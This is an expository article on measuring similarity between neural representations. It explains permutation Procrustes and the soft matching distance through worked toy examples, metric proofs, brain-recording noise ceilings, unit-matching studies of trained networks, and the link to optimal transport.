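# Soft matching distance and permutation Procrustes for comparing neural representations

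## What does it mean for two neural representations to be the same?

Permutation Procrustes and the soft matching distance measure how alike two populations of neurons are. The populations may be layers of artificial networks, recordings from brains, or one of each. Both methods pair units across the two populations by how they respond to the same stimuli. Permutation Procrustes finds the best one-to-one pairing. The soft matching distance (Khosla and Williams, 2023, *Soft Matching Distance*) lets a unit split its weight among several partners, so it also works when the populations differ in size.

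Soft matching distance and permutation Procrustes belong to a wider field, the study of how similarly different systems, biological or artificial, represent the world. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls this field representational alignment. Neuroscientists use such comparisons to ask which network best models a brain area, or whether monkeys and humans share a code in some region. Machine learning researchers use them to check whether a vision model organises images the way people do. Unlike most popular measures in the field, the two matching measures keep track of which unit does what, and researchers disagree about whether that is worth doing.

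### Responses, tuning and geometry

Every comparison starts from a response matrix, which records how each of a system's N units responds to each of M stimuli, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. A unit is any single measured channel, such as an artificial neuron, a channel of a convolutional network, a recorded brain cell, or a small block of tissue in a scanner. Each column is one unit's tuning curve, and each row is the whole population's response pattern to one stimulus, which one can picture as a point in a space with one axis per unit.

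The phrase "tuning curve" is older than this use of it. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) gives the classic example from Hubel and Wiesel's recordings of cat visual cortex, where a neuron's firing rate follows a bell-shaped curve as an edge rotates. Photographs and sentences don't vary along a single property like orientation that could go on the horizontal axis, so for them the tuning curve is just a list of M numbers, one for each stimulus.

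Subtracting one response matrix from the other is a poor way to compare them because only their rows correspond. Both systems saw the same stimuli, but unit 17 of one network has no special relation to unit 17 of another, and the cells of two brains carry no common labels. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, point out that if someone shuffles the order of a network's units, subtraction will show a difference between the network and itself. So before comparing representations, we have to decide which differences to ignore, and the order of the units is clearly one of them.

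Whether two representations that differ only by a rotation count as the same is contested. The representational geometry of a population consists of the distances and angles between its response patterns. Tuning curves determine this geometry, because we can compute the distances and angles from them. But the geometry doesn't determine the tuning curves, as Kriegeskorte and Wei's simplest population shows. It has two neurons whose responses to an edge vary as sine waves as the edge turns, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. If we plot one response against the other, the turning edge traces a circle. Rotating this circle about its centre leaves the distances between its points unchanged, but it changes their projections onto each neuron's axis, so each neuron's response peaks at a different orientation.

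Rotating a population of sine-wave tuning curves only shifts them. In general, a rotation replaces every tuning curve with a weighted mixture of all the old ones, and it can turn single-peaked curves into curves with many bumps and dips. The geometry leaves out how information is distributed, as Kriegeskorte and Wei put it, so it doesn't show whether a few selective neurons carry the difference between two stimuli or the whole population does. But if the noise is equal in all directions and the same for every stimulus, the geometry alone determines how well a linear decoder can tell any stimuli apart. A downstream reader that can weight its inputs freely does equally well with the tuning curves from before or after the rotation, which is the best reason to think that geometry might be enough.

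### Three small populations

A toy example with four stimuli, A to D, illustrates the options. Population X has two units, with tuning curves x₁ = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and x₂ = (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. Population Y is X rotated by 45 degrees, which gives y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. Population Z has three units, two with tuning curve x₁ and one with x₂.

| Stimulus | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
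|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| B | −0.71 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| D | 0 | −0.71 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |

Each tuning curve sums to zero and has length one, so the inner product of two curves is also their correlation.

The four response patterns of X, plotted in the plane, form a square with its corners on the axes. Those of Y form the same square rotated by 45 degrees. In both populations, A and B are √2 apart, C and D are √2 apart, and the other four pairs are at distance 1. The geometry is therefore identical, but the tuning differs, because each unit of X responds to only two stimuli while each unit of Y responds to all four. No tuning curve in X has a correlation above 0.71 with any tuning curve in Y.

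Whereas Y shares X's geometry but not its tuning, Z has the same kinds of tuning curves as X but a different geometry. Z contains all of X's tuning curves, one of them twice. The duplicate stretches the square, so A and B are now 2 apart while C and D are still √2 apart, and no overall change of scale undoes that.

### What a comparison may ignore

Which of these pairs counts as "the same" depends on the changes a measure disregards. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, arrange the options in a hierarchy, and it works well as a ladder. On the bottom rung a measure ignores only the reordering of units. On the middle rung it ignores every orthogonal transformation, meaning any rotation or reflection of the response space; reorderings are a special case of these. On the top rung it ignores any invertible linear map,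 which may stretch and skew the space as well, so that neither distances nor angles survive. (Many measures also disregard a constant shift of the responses and an overall change of scale. Centring and rescaling the data takes care of both, and few people argue about it.)

The argument for treating two representations as the same when they differ only by an invertible linear map is that the next layer of the network can apply the inverse in its own weights, which leaves the output unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) raises two objections. First, it proves that when a population has at least as many units as there are stimuli, a measure invariant to these maps gives the same score to every representation of full rank, because some linear map will turn any one of them into any other. Convolutional layers are often that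 wide. Second, training is itself sensitive to linear maps. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different random starts end up with similar large principal components. A measure that ignores scale cannot distinguish a pair of networks that share those large components from a pair that share only the small ones.

Kornblith and colleagues therefore treat representations that differ by a rotation as the same. They argue that if the initial weights have no preferred direction, applying a fixed rotation to the activations doesn't change how training proceeds. This is a good argument about the layer that receives the activations, but a weaker one about the layer that produces them, where a nonlinearity usually acts on each unit separately. Khosla and Williams give this as their main theoretical reason for allowing only permutations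 of units.

The standard measures fall into place as follows.

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two systems' tables of dissimilarities between stimuli. With Euclidean distance as the dissimilarity it sits on the middle rung, but Klabunde and colleagues note that this depends on the dissimilarity chosen. One common choice, one minus the correlation between two patterns across units, does not survive rotation: in Y, stimulus C drives both units equally, so its pattern is flat and has no defined correlation with anything, while in X it does.
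- Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) compares geometry on a scale from 0 to 1 and sits on the middle rung.
- The Procrustes distance, also on the middle rung, is the distance that remains after the best rotation or reflection of one population.
- Linear predictivity is how well a linear regression from one population's units predicts the other's responses. It reaches the top rung on one side only: an invertible linear map of the predicting units leaves the score alone, and a map of the predicted units can change it.

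Linear CKA, Procrustes and linear predictivity all treat X and Y as a perfect match. Linear predictivity also gives X and Z a perfect score in both directions. Permutation Procrustes and soft matching are stricter and treat X and Y as different. The choice of measure can therefore reverse a conclusion. For this reason, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) warns against treating the measures as interchangeable.

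### When a score is a distance

Some of these measures are distances in the mathematical sense and some only look like it. A metric d has to satisfy three axioms:

1. d(X, Y) = 0 exactly when X and Y are equivalent.
2. d(X, Y) = d(Y, X).
3. d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, W) + d(W, Y) for any third population W, the triangle inequality.

The chosen rung determines what "equivalent" means in the first axiom. The distance between X and Y from the example is zero on the middle rung but not on the bottom rung.

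The other two axioms are useful for tasks such as clustering. Suppose someone wants to sort a few hundred networks into families, and networks P and Q are each 0.1 from network R. The triangle inequality guarantees that P and Q are at most 0.2 apart, so all three can safely go in one family. Without the inequality, P and Q could be almost unrelated. Linear regression violates the second axiom, symmetry, because its score depends on which population is the predictor. RSA and CKA are symmetric but, as Williams and colleagues observe, fail the triangle inequality in their usual form, though small changes can often fix such measures.

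They also show how to build a metric by taking the smallest distance between X and Y after Y undergoes any transformation from an allowed set. The result is a metric if the set is a group (its members can be combined and undone without leaving it) and every member preserves distances. Reorderings, rotations and reflections meet both conditions. Maps that stretch the space don't preserve distances, so a metric that allows for them first needs whitening, a preprocessing step that evens out the variance in all directions. The triangle inequality matters little for ranking two candidate models of a single brain area, but it matters a lot for mapping hundreds of networks.

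### Brain recordings and their noise

Brain measurements add a further difficulty because they are noisy and often coarse. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygenation and gives one signal per voxel, a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons. A voxel's tuning curve therefore reflects their pooled activity, so agreement between voxels is only indirect evidence about single cells.

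Khosla and Williams, like Wu and colleagues, took their human brain responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), described in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Allen, St-Yves and colleagues, 2022). Eight people, chosen from fourteen for the quality of their data, each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs over a year while a high-field scanner recorded their brain responses in voxels 1.8 millimetres across. The design called for showing each photograph three times and included 1,000 photographs common to all participants. A matching measure needs these shared photographs so that the response matrices of different brains have the same rows. Only four participants completed all 40 planned sessions, and the two matching studies each use four people.

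A voxel does not respond identically to the same photograph twice, so even a perfect model of it would not predict its responses perfectly. The best attainable score is called the noise ceiling. Allen and colleagues compute it for each voxel as the share of the variance in its responses that comes from the stimulus. For a typical voxel in visual cortex, the noise ceiling is 36%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.60, so a model that reaches 0.5 is close to the best possible score. The maximum is lower still when both sides of the comparison are noisy. Two voxels with the same underlying tuning, each measured at this reliability, would be expected to correlate at only about 0.36.

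### Does individual tuning matter?

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether to describe the brain at the level of single neurons or whole populations, and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia et al., 2026) traces the same argument through research on language models. The evidence for single neurons includes cells in visual cortex tuned to edges, and neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that fire for one particular person across different formats. The evidence for populations includes neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques that respond to several task variables at once and change their tuning with the context, a property known as mixed selectivity. The units of Y are a small example of mixed selectivity. In language models, some researchers have found individual units that track grammatical number or emotional tone. Others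 recover meaning from directions across many units, and observe that single units often respond to several unrelated things.

The right method for comparing representations depends on whether their axes are arbitrary. If they are, studying single units reveals no more than studying random directions would. But if the axes are meaningful, every rotation-invariant measure discards real structure.

Mixed selectivity alone does not show whether networks share unit tunings, because a unit may respond to an odd mixture of things and the same mixture may recur in another network. de Varda and colleagues therefore separate the claim that unit tunings recur across systems from the claim that those tunings correspond to features people can name. Matching measures can test the first claim without anyone interpreting the units. Khosla and Williams call this first claim the convergent basis hypothesis,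 or "tuning matters". They contrast it with the arbitrary basis hypothesis, or "geometry is all you need", a slogan taken from the title of a 2022 neuroscience workshop.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about networks trained from different random starts. Suppose one network arrives at population X and a second arrives at the same square of response patterns, possibly rotated. If the basis is arbitrary, the second square may lie at any angle, and Y is as likely as X. If tuning matters, the second network lands near X more often than expected by chance, and its axes are called privileged. Linear CKA and the Procrustes distance give the same value at every angle, so neither can distinguish the two cases. A matching measure can, and it can also detect intermediate cases, such as the "partially canonical" axes that de Varda and colleagues report for language models.

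## How does permutation Procrustes pair units one to one?

Before anyone can ask whether two networks share unit tunings, they need to know which unit of one network to compare with which unit of the other. Permutation Procrustes answers this with the complete one-to-one pairing that leaves the smallest difference between the two response matrices. If X and Y each have M stimuli and N units, the distance is

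d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YP‖, over all N × N permutation matrices P.

A permutation matrix has a single 1 in every row and every column, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying Y by P only reorders Y's columns. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Permutation Procrustes may pair unit 5 of X with unit 31 of Y. But using the distance means assuming that some complete one-to-one pairing is the right comparison. Every unit gets exactly one partner, even if nothing in the other population resembles it, and no two units can share a partner.

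Permutation Procrustes is named after classical Procrustes analysis, a statistical method for comparing shapes. The analyst marks the same landmarks on two shapes, then shifts, scales and rotates one shape until its landmarks lie as close as possible to the other's. In neural comparisons, the stimuli serve as the landmarks, and permutation Procrustes replaces the rotation with a reordering of the axes. Khosla and Williams prefer the name "one-to-one matching distance", to avoid confusion with the ordinary Procrustes distance. Klabunde and colleagues note that the two names refer to the same measure.

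### Two units by hand

Populations X and Y from the toy example have two units each, so there are four possible pairs.

| Pair | Correlation | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and y₁ | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| x₁ and y₂ | −0.71 | 3.41 |
| x₂ and y₁ | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| x₂ and y₂ | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Only two complete pairings are possible. Pairing x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂ gives a mean correlation of 0.707 and a total squared distance of 1.17, so the distance is 1.082. The other pairing gives a mean correlation of 0 and a distance of 2. The one-to-one matching distance is the smaller value, 1.082, even though rotating Y back by 45 degrees would make the two populations identical.

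For tuning curves with mean zero and length one, as here, the distance and the mean correlation r of the matched pairs carry the same information:

d² = 2N(1 − r).

Because of the factor N, the distance increases with population size even when the mean correlation stays the same. With 200 units in each population and r still at 0.707, the distance would be 10.8. Many analysts first divide each response matrix by its Frobenius norm, which removes this factor and changes the distance from 1.082 to 0.765.

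If Y were X rotated by some angle θ up to 90 degrees, the best mean correlation would be cos θ. A rotation of 10 degrees barely lowers the score (to 0.985), while a rotation of 90 degrees lowers it to 0. The score is 0 even though the axes line up again after a quarter turn, because the rotated population consists of x₂ and −x₁, so one tuning curve is inverted. Permutation Procrustes treats a unit that responds to A and is suppressed by B as the opposite of a unit that does the reverse.

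### Why nobody has to try every pairing

N units allow N! pairings, which is 3.6 million for ten units and about 10⁸⁹ for a convolutional layer with 64 channels. Checking them all is out of the question. Fortunately the cost of a pairing is just a sum over its pairs. Each column of YP is a single column of Y. If σ(i) is the number of the unit that P puts opposite unit i of X, then

‖X − YP‖² = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y_σ(i)‖².

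The squared distance between units xᵢ and yⱼ doesn't depend on how the other units are paired, so we can compute all the squared distances once and store them in an N × N table C, with Cᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖². The best pairing is the set of N cells, one from each row and one from each column, with the smallest sum.

There are still N! ways to pick the cells, so the next step is to allow fractions. Let A be a table with Aᵢⱼ = 1 where xᵢ goes with yⱼ and 0 elsewhere, so that the total cost is Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼCᵢⱼ. (A is the transpose of P, though Khosla and Williams use one letter for both in their proof. This swaps an index but leaves the minimum unchanged.) Now let the entries of A be any nonnegative numbers, as long as every row and column still sums to 1. Such a table is called doubly stochastic.

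Khosla and Williams describe this as a shipping problem. N warehouses each hold one unit of material, N other warehouses each need one unit, and Cᵢⱼ is the price of shipping a unit from i to j. A warehouse may now split its unit among several others that need material.

Allowing splits adds candidates, so the minimum cannot go up. It could go down if splitting were ever cheaper than pairing, and then the relaxed problem would have a different answer from the original one. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem rules this out. According to the theorem, every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Take the table that sends 70% of each unit in X to the partner with the same number in Y and 30% to the other one:

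| | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The fractional table is 0.7 times the first pairing plus 0.3 times the second. Because the total cost is linear in A, the table's cost is the same mixture of the two pairings' costs, 0.7 × 1.17 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.02. A weighted average is never smaller than the smallest number in it, so at least one of the pairings that make up a fractional table has a cost no higher than the table's. The minimum cost over all doubly stochastic tables therefore equals the minimum over permutations.

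The theorem has a short constructive proof. The entries in any k rows of a doubly stochastic table sum to k. Each column sums to only 1, so the positive entries in those rows must span at least k columns. By Hall's marriage theorem, the table therefore has N positive cells with one in each row and each column, and these cells form a permutation. Subtracting the smallest of their values from all N cells leaves a table whose row and column sums are still equal, but with at least one more zero. Repeating this until every entry is zero breaks the table down into permutations.

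If two one-to-one pairings are both optimal, every mixture of them is also optimal. An optimal solution can therefore be fractional, but it is never better than the best one-to-one pairing.

The relaxation turns a search through N! separate points into a linear programme, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Any local minimum of a linear programme is also a global minimum. The corners of the allowed region are exactly the permutation matrices, and a solver can move from one corner to another with a lower value until no lower one is left.

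In practice, people use algorithms designed for this problem, which is called the linear assignment problem. Williams and colleagues use one by Jonker and Volgenant, and point to an implementation in the Python library SciPy, called linear_sum_assignment. The algorithm adds units one at a time. When the best partner for a new unit is already taken, it finds the chain of re-pairings that makes room with the least increase in total mismatch.

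A simpler method, which repeatedly takes the best remaining pair, can miss the best overall pairing. In the toy example, three of the four possible pairs tie at 0.71. Matching x₂ with y₁ first forces x₁ to pair with y₂ at −0.71, which gives the worse of the two possible pairings.

If each layer has N units and M rows of responses, computing the inner products between all pairs of tuning curves takes time proportional to MN². Solving the assignment takes time proportional to N³ at worst, so the total is O(MN² + N³). Which term is larger depends on the layer. In a convolutional layer, analysts often treat each channel as a unit and each position in each image as a separate row. A layer with 96 channels and 55 × 55 positions therefore has about three million rows for a thousand images. Computing the inner products takes about 28 billion multiplications, while N³ is under a million. For a fully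 connected layer with 4,096 units and a thousand images, N³ is about four times MN².

### Why the result is a metric

Permutation Procrustes is a metric because reorderings form a group and preserve distances, the two conditions that Williams and colleagues require. They form a group because leaving the order unchanged counts as a reordering, two reorderings in a row make a third, and another reordering can undo any of them. They preserve distances because reordering the columns of two matrices in the same way only rearranges the entries of their difference.

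The first axiom holds because the distance is zero exactly when X = YP for some permutation matrix P, which means the two populations have the same tuning curves, possibly in a different order.

The permutation Procrustes distance is symmetric because every reordering has an inverse. Applying P⁻¹ to both X and YP gives ‖X − YP‖ = ‖XP⁻¹ − Y‖. Each reordering that fits Y to X therefore has an inverse that fits X to Y with the same difference, so the two minima are equal.

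For the triangle inequality, take a third population W. Let P be the best reordering of W to fit X, and Q the best reordering of Y to fit W. Applying Q and then P is one possible way to fit Y to X, though perhaps not the best, so

d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YQP‖ ≤ ‖X − WP‖ + ‖WP − YQP‖ = d(X, W) + d(W, Y).

The second step is the ordinary triangle inequality for matrices. The last step cancels P, which is valid because P preserves distances. In terms of units, if x₃ is paired with w₇ and w₇ with y₂, then x₃ can be paired with y₂. The best pairing found by searching directly from X to Y is therefore at least as good as the one these chains give.

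The toy example satisfies the triangle inequality. Rotating Y another 45 degrees gives a third population, Z. The distance from X to Y is 1.082, and so is the distance from Y to Z. Z is rotated 90 degrees from X, and the distance between them is 2, which is less than the sum of the other two distances, 2.165.

The proof depends on every part of the group property. For example, if two units of X could share a partner in Y, the matching would have no inverse and the argument for symmetry would fail.

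### An early test on trained networks

Researchers paired units across networks before the metric existed. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks trained from different random starts learn the same features. One practical reason was that averaging the weights of separately trained networks works badly, and they suggested that matching the units first might help.

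Li and colleagues trained four versions of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network with five convolutional layers, on the photographs of ImageNet. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. They correlated every channel of one network with every channel in the same layer of another, then looked for the one-to-one pairing with the largest sum of correlations. For standardised tuning curves, this pairing also minimises the matching distance. They name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for this step, but its standard form maximises the number of pairs and ignores weights, so a replication would need an assignment solver. When they repeated the comparison with mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear dependence, seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

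Many units had nearly perfect counterparts, but 17% of units in the first convolutional layer had no match with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. These figures alone are not enough to tell whether the networks agree more than they would by chance, since that also depends on how many units would pass 0.5 if one network's axes pointed in random directions.

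A poor match can mean that a feature is unique to one network, but Li and colleagues suggest that it can also occur when two networks use different numbers of filters for the same feature. If one network uses six filters to cover human faces and the other uses five, five of the six can be matched well, but the sixth is paired with a leftover filter that may have nothing to do with faces. This can happen even when the two layers are the same size. For example, a population with tuning curves x₁, x₁ and x₂ contains the same two kinds of unit as one with x₁, x₂ and x₂, but the best pairing still matches an x₁ with an x₂, and the mean correlation is only 0.67.

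Li and colleagues also tested whether a unit in one network corresponds to a small group of units in the other. They predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, a moderate penalty hardly changed the error (0.172, against 0.170 without it), and a slightly stronger one left an average of 4.7 units per prediction, with an error of 0.235. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units per prediction was enough to give an error of 0.392, against 0.372 without the penalty. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues drew no strong conclusions about them.

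They interpret the early layers as containing small groups of units that cover the same subspaces in both networks, though the individual axes within a group often differ. If so, a complete one-to-one pairing describes some units well and others poorly. A low matching score could then mean either that two networks have different features or that they divide the same features differently among their units.

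### Populations of different sizes

The distance is also undefined when the populations have different numbers of units. X has two tuning curves and Z has three, so no permutation matrix can make the subtraction possible. This rules out comparisons between most pairs of architectures, and between almost any network and a brain recording.

Williams and colleagues propose first giving the two matrices the same number of columns, either by adding columns of zeros to the smaller one or by reducing the larger one with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the units with a smaller number of weighted mixtures that keep as much of the variance as possible. Both methods are reasonable for the Procrustes distance, because a column of zeros adds an empty dimension without changing the geometry, and PCA that keeps all the components is only a rotation. However, both are poor choices for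 comparing the tunings of individual units.

Zero-padding adds silent units, and some real units must pair with them. When X is padded with a silent third unit, x₁ and x₂ match two units of Z perfectly, and the duplicate of x₁ in Z pairs with the silent unit. The distance is 1. It would also be 1 if the extra unit in Z had a completely new tuning curve of the same length, so the measure no longer distinguishes a duplicate of a unit in X from a unit whose tuning curve X lacks.

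A difference in the number of units can also dominate the distance. When 64 units are compared with 256 and every tuning curve has length one, the 192 leftover units add 192 to the squared distance regardless of their tuning. The distance is then 13.9 if all 64 real pairs match perfectly and 17.9 if none correlate.

PCA distorts the comparison more, because it replaces the units whose tuning is being compared. The two principal components of Z are √2 x₁ and x₂, which correlate perfectly with the units of X as long as neither sign is flipped (PCA leaves the signs arbitrary). Every rotation of Z has the same two components, so a rotated population in which all three units mixed x₁ with x₂ would get the same perfect score. Running PCA first therefore removes the sensitivity to rotation that was the reason to choose a matching measure.

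A better repair changes the pairing rule instead of the units. In the shipping problem, splitting a sender's stock never saves money when there are as many senders as receivers. Splitting becomes unavoidable with two senders and three receivers, and the soft matching distance uses it to pair unequal numbers of units.

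## How does soft matching compare populations of different sizes?

The soft matching distance keeps the shipping problem behind permutation Procrustes but changes the amounts. Each of the Nx units of X starts with 1/Nx of the material and each of the Ny units of Y needs 1/Ny, so supply and demand both add up to 1 whatever the population sizes. The price of shipping from xᵢ to yⱼ is still the squared distance between their tuning curves. Khosla and Williams define the distance as the square root of the lowest possible total cost:

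d(X, Y)² = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖².

The table T is the transport plan, and its entry Tᵢⱼ is the amount moved from xᵢ to yⱼ. No entry may be negative, every row must sum to 1/Nx, and every column must sum to 1/Ny. The set of all such tables is called the transportation polytope.

When both populations have N units, the transport plans are the doubly stochastic tables of the one-to-one problem divided by N. This divides the objective by N for every plan, so a one-to-one pairing is still optimal. The soft matching distance is therefore the one-to-one distance divided by √N. For the toy populations X and Y, it is 1.082/√2 = 0.765, and it does not change for larger populations with the same mean correlation.

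When two populations are the same size, the soft matching distance therefore differs from the permutation Procrustes distance only in scale. Splitting a unit's weight among several units doesn't lower the distance, even if one population has more units of one kind than the other.

### Two units against three

The toy population Z contains two copies of x₁ (z₁ and z₂) and one of x₂ (z₃). Each unit of X must send out a total weight of 1/2, and each unit of Z must receive 1/3. The unit x₁ can supply all of z₁ and half of z₂. The unit x₂ supplies all of z₃, and its remaining 1/6 has to go to z₂.

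| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Only the weight moved from x₂ to z₂ adds to the distance. The squared distance between these two tuning curves is 2, so the weighted sum is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3, and the soft matching distance is its square root, 0.577. The average correlation is 5/6, because 5/6 of the weight joins identical tuning curves and the rest joins uncorrelated ones.

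No other plan does better, because x₁ has only 1/2 of the weight to send to the two units with the same tuning, and z₃ can receive only 1/3 from x₂. At most 5/6 of the weight can therefore move between units with the same tuning. The same argument works for any populations made up of a few mutually uncorrelated types of tuning. The best average correlation is then the sum, over the types, of the smaller of each type's shares in the two populations.

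The lowest cost is unique, but more than one plan may achieve it. Since z₁ and z₂ are identical, each could take 1/4 from x₁ and 1/12 from x₂ at the same total cost. Ties like this one matter when interpreting individual matches in a transport plan.

Unlike zero-padding, soft matching distinguishes a duplicate unit from a new one. Replacing the duplicate with a new, uncorrelated unit raises the distance from 0.577 to 0.816, because only 2/3 of the weight can then move between identical tuning curves.

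Soft matching is equivalent to copying units until both populations are the same size, then matching them one-to-one. Suppose we copy every unit of X three times and every unit of Z twice, so that both populations have six units. X becomes three copies of x₁ and three of x₂, and Z becomes four of x₁ and two of x₂. The best one-to-one pairing matches five of the six pairs perfectly, which gives the same answer as before. Dividing each unit's weight among its copies doesn't change the distance, so this works for populations of any size, provided we copy both up to a common multiple. It is an inefficient way to compute the distance, though, because populations of 64 and 100 units would each have to grow to 1,600.

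### From distance to correlation

Many people would rather report a correlation than a distance. For any transport plan, expanding the square gives

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² = (1/Nx) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² + (1/Ny) Σⱼ ‖yⱼ‖² − 2 Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ xᵢᵀyⱼ.

The row and column sums of T are fixed, so the first two terms on the right are the same for every plan. Minimising the total squared distance therefore means maximising the last sum, the average inner product between matched tuning curves. If every tuning curve has mean zero and length one, the inner products are correlations, and their maximum is the soft matching score s. The first two terms then each equal 1, which leaves

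d² = 2(1 − s).

For X and Z, this is 2(1 − 5/6) = 1/3, as before. When the tuning curves differ in length, the plan with the lowest squared distance still has the highest average inner product, but it may not have the highest average correlation. The result can therefore depend on how an analyst normalises the data.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes the score as the expected correlation between two units, one from each population, drawn at random according to the transport plan. Tᵢⱼ is the probability of drawing xᵢ together with yⱼ, and every unit within a population is equally likely to be drawn. The best plan pairs units so that they are as similar as possible on average.

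The score can be negative, although Khosla and Williams describe it as lying between zero and one. If each population has a single unit and the two have opposite tuning, the score is −1 and the distance is 2. Negative scores are harder to get with more units, because the matching can always spread the weight evenly over all pairs. The average correlation is then the inner product of the two populations' mean tuning curves. The score can't be lower than that, so it is negative only if the mean tuning curves are negatively correlated. Even that doesn't guarantee a negative score. For X and its inverted copy {−x₁, −x₂}, the mean curves are exact opposites, yet pairing x₁ with −x₂ and x₂ with −x₁ gives a score of 0.

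Although the score and the distance carry the same information, 1 − s does not satisfy the triangle inequality. X and Y differ by a 45-degree rotation, which gives 1 − s = 0.293. Rotating Y by another 45 degrees gives 0.293 again for the second step, but 1 − s between the start and the end is 1, which exceeds the sum of 0.586. The distance therefore needs the square root in its definition to be a metric. Wu and colleagues omit the square root, which leaves the optimal plan unchanged but violates the triangle inequality.

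Wu and colleagues also compute their score differently, using the optimal plan to build a weighted mixture of one population's units for every unit of the other. They then correlate each unit with its mixture and average the results. The two scores agree at equal sizes whenever the plan is one-to-one, but the mixtures usually score higher at unequal sizes. The mixture for z₂ contains equal parts of x₁ and x₂, and its correlation with z₂ is 0.71, whereas the average of the two separate correlations is 0.5. Predicting Z from X therefore gives a score of 0.90 instead of 0.83. Predicting X from Z with the same plan gives 0.95, and switching to the equally optimal plan that splits both z₁ and z₂ changes the 0.90 to 0.97. The score of Khosla and Williams doesn't depend on the direction or on how a solver breaks ties, so it is safer to report, and scores from the two versions shouldn't go in the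 same table.

### Populations as distributions

We can plot each tuning curve as a point in a space with one axis per stimulus. A population is then a cloud of points, each with an equal share of the probability. Comparing two such clouds is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematical study of how to turn one distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible.

Optimal transport goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Gaspard Monge, who wanted to move a pile of sand into a new shape with the least effort. In his version, everything at one point has to go to the same destination. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) explains why this is too strict for point clouds. Four points of weight 1/4 can move onto two points of weight 1/2, but the reverse is impossible because each heavier point would have to split between two destinations.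 Between X and Z, Monge's problem has no solution in either direction. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich relaxed the problem by allowing the weight at a point to split. A solution then always exists, and transposing the table of weights moved between points turns any plan from X to Y into a plan from Y to X with the same transport cost.

When the cost is squared distance, the square root of Kantorovich's minimum is called the 2-Wasserstein distance. Khosla and Williams point out that the soft matching distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance between two sets of equally weighted tuning curves. Results already proved for the 2-Wasserstein distance, including its metric properties, therefore also apply to the soft matching distance.

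Soft matching needs its own proof of the triangle inequality, because a plan that splits weight is not a reordering. The proof that Peyré and Cuturi give joins two plans together. Take a third population W with Nw units, and let P be the best plan from X to W and Q the best plan from W to Y. Each unit wⱼ receives 1/Nw from X and sends on 1/Nw to Y. Suppose it divides every incoming shipment in the same proportions. Then the total that travels from xᵢ to yₖ is

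Sᵢₖ = Nw Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ Qⱼₖ.

Each row of S sums to 1/Nx and each column to 1/Ny, so S is a valid plan from X to Y. On every route, the distance from xᵢ to yₖ is at most the distance from xᵢ to wⱼ plus the distance from wⱼ to yₖ. By Minkowski's inequality, the root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so the root mean square distance under S is at most d(X, W) + d(W, Y). The best plan from X to Y has a root mean square distance no larger than that of S, so d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, W) + d(W, Y), which is the triangle inequality.

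*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) also uses transport plans between units, to measure how well each layer of one network matches each layer of another. It then fits another transport plan between the layers themselves, so it can align networks that differ in depth as well as width.

### What a distance of zero means

The 2-Wasserstein distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For neural populations, this means that the same tuning curves occur in the same proportions, though the number of units may differ. For example, the distance between X = {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂} is zero because each unit of X can divide its weight of 1/2 equally between two identical copies of itself.

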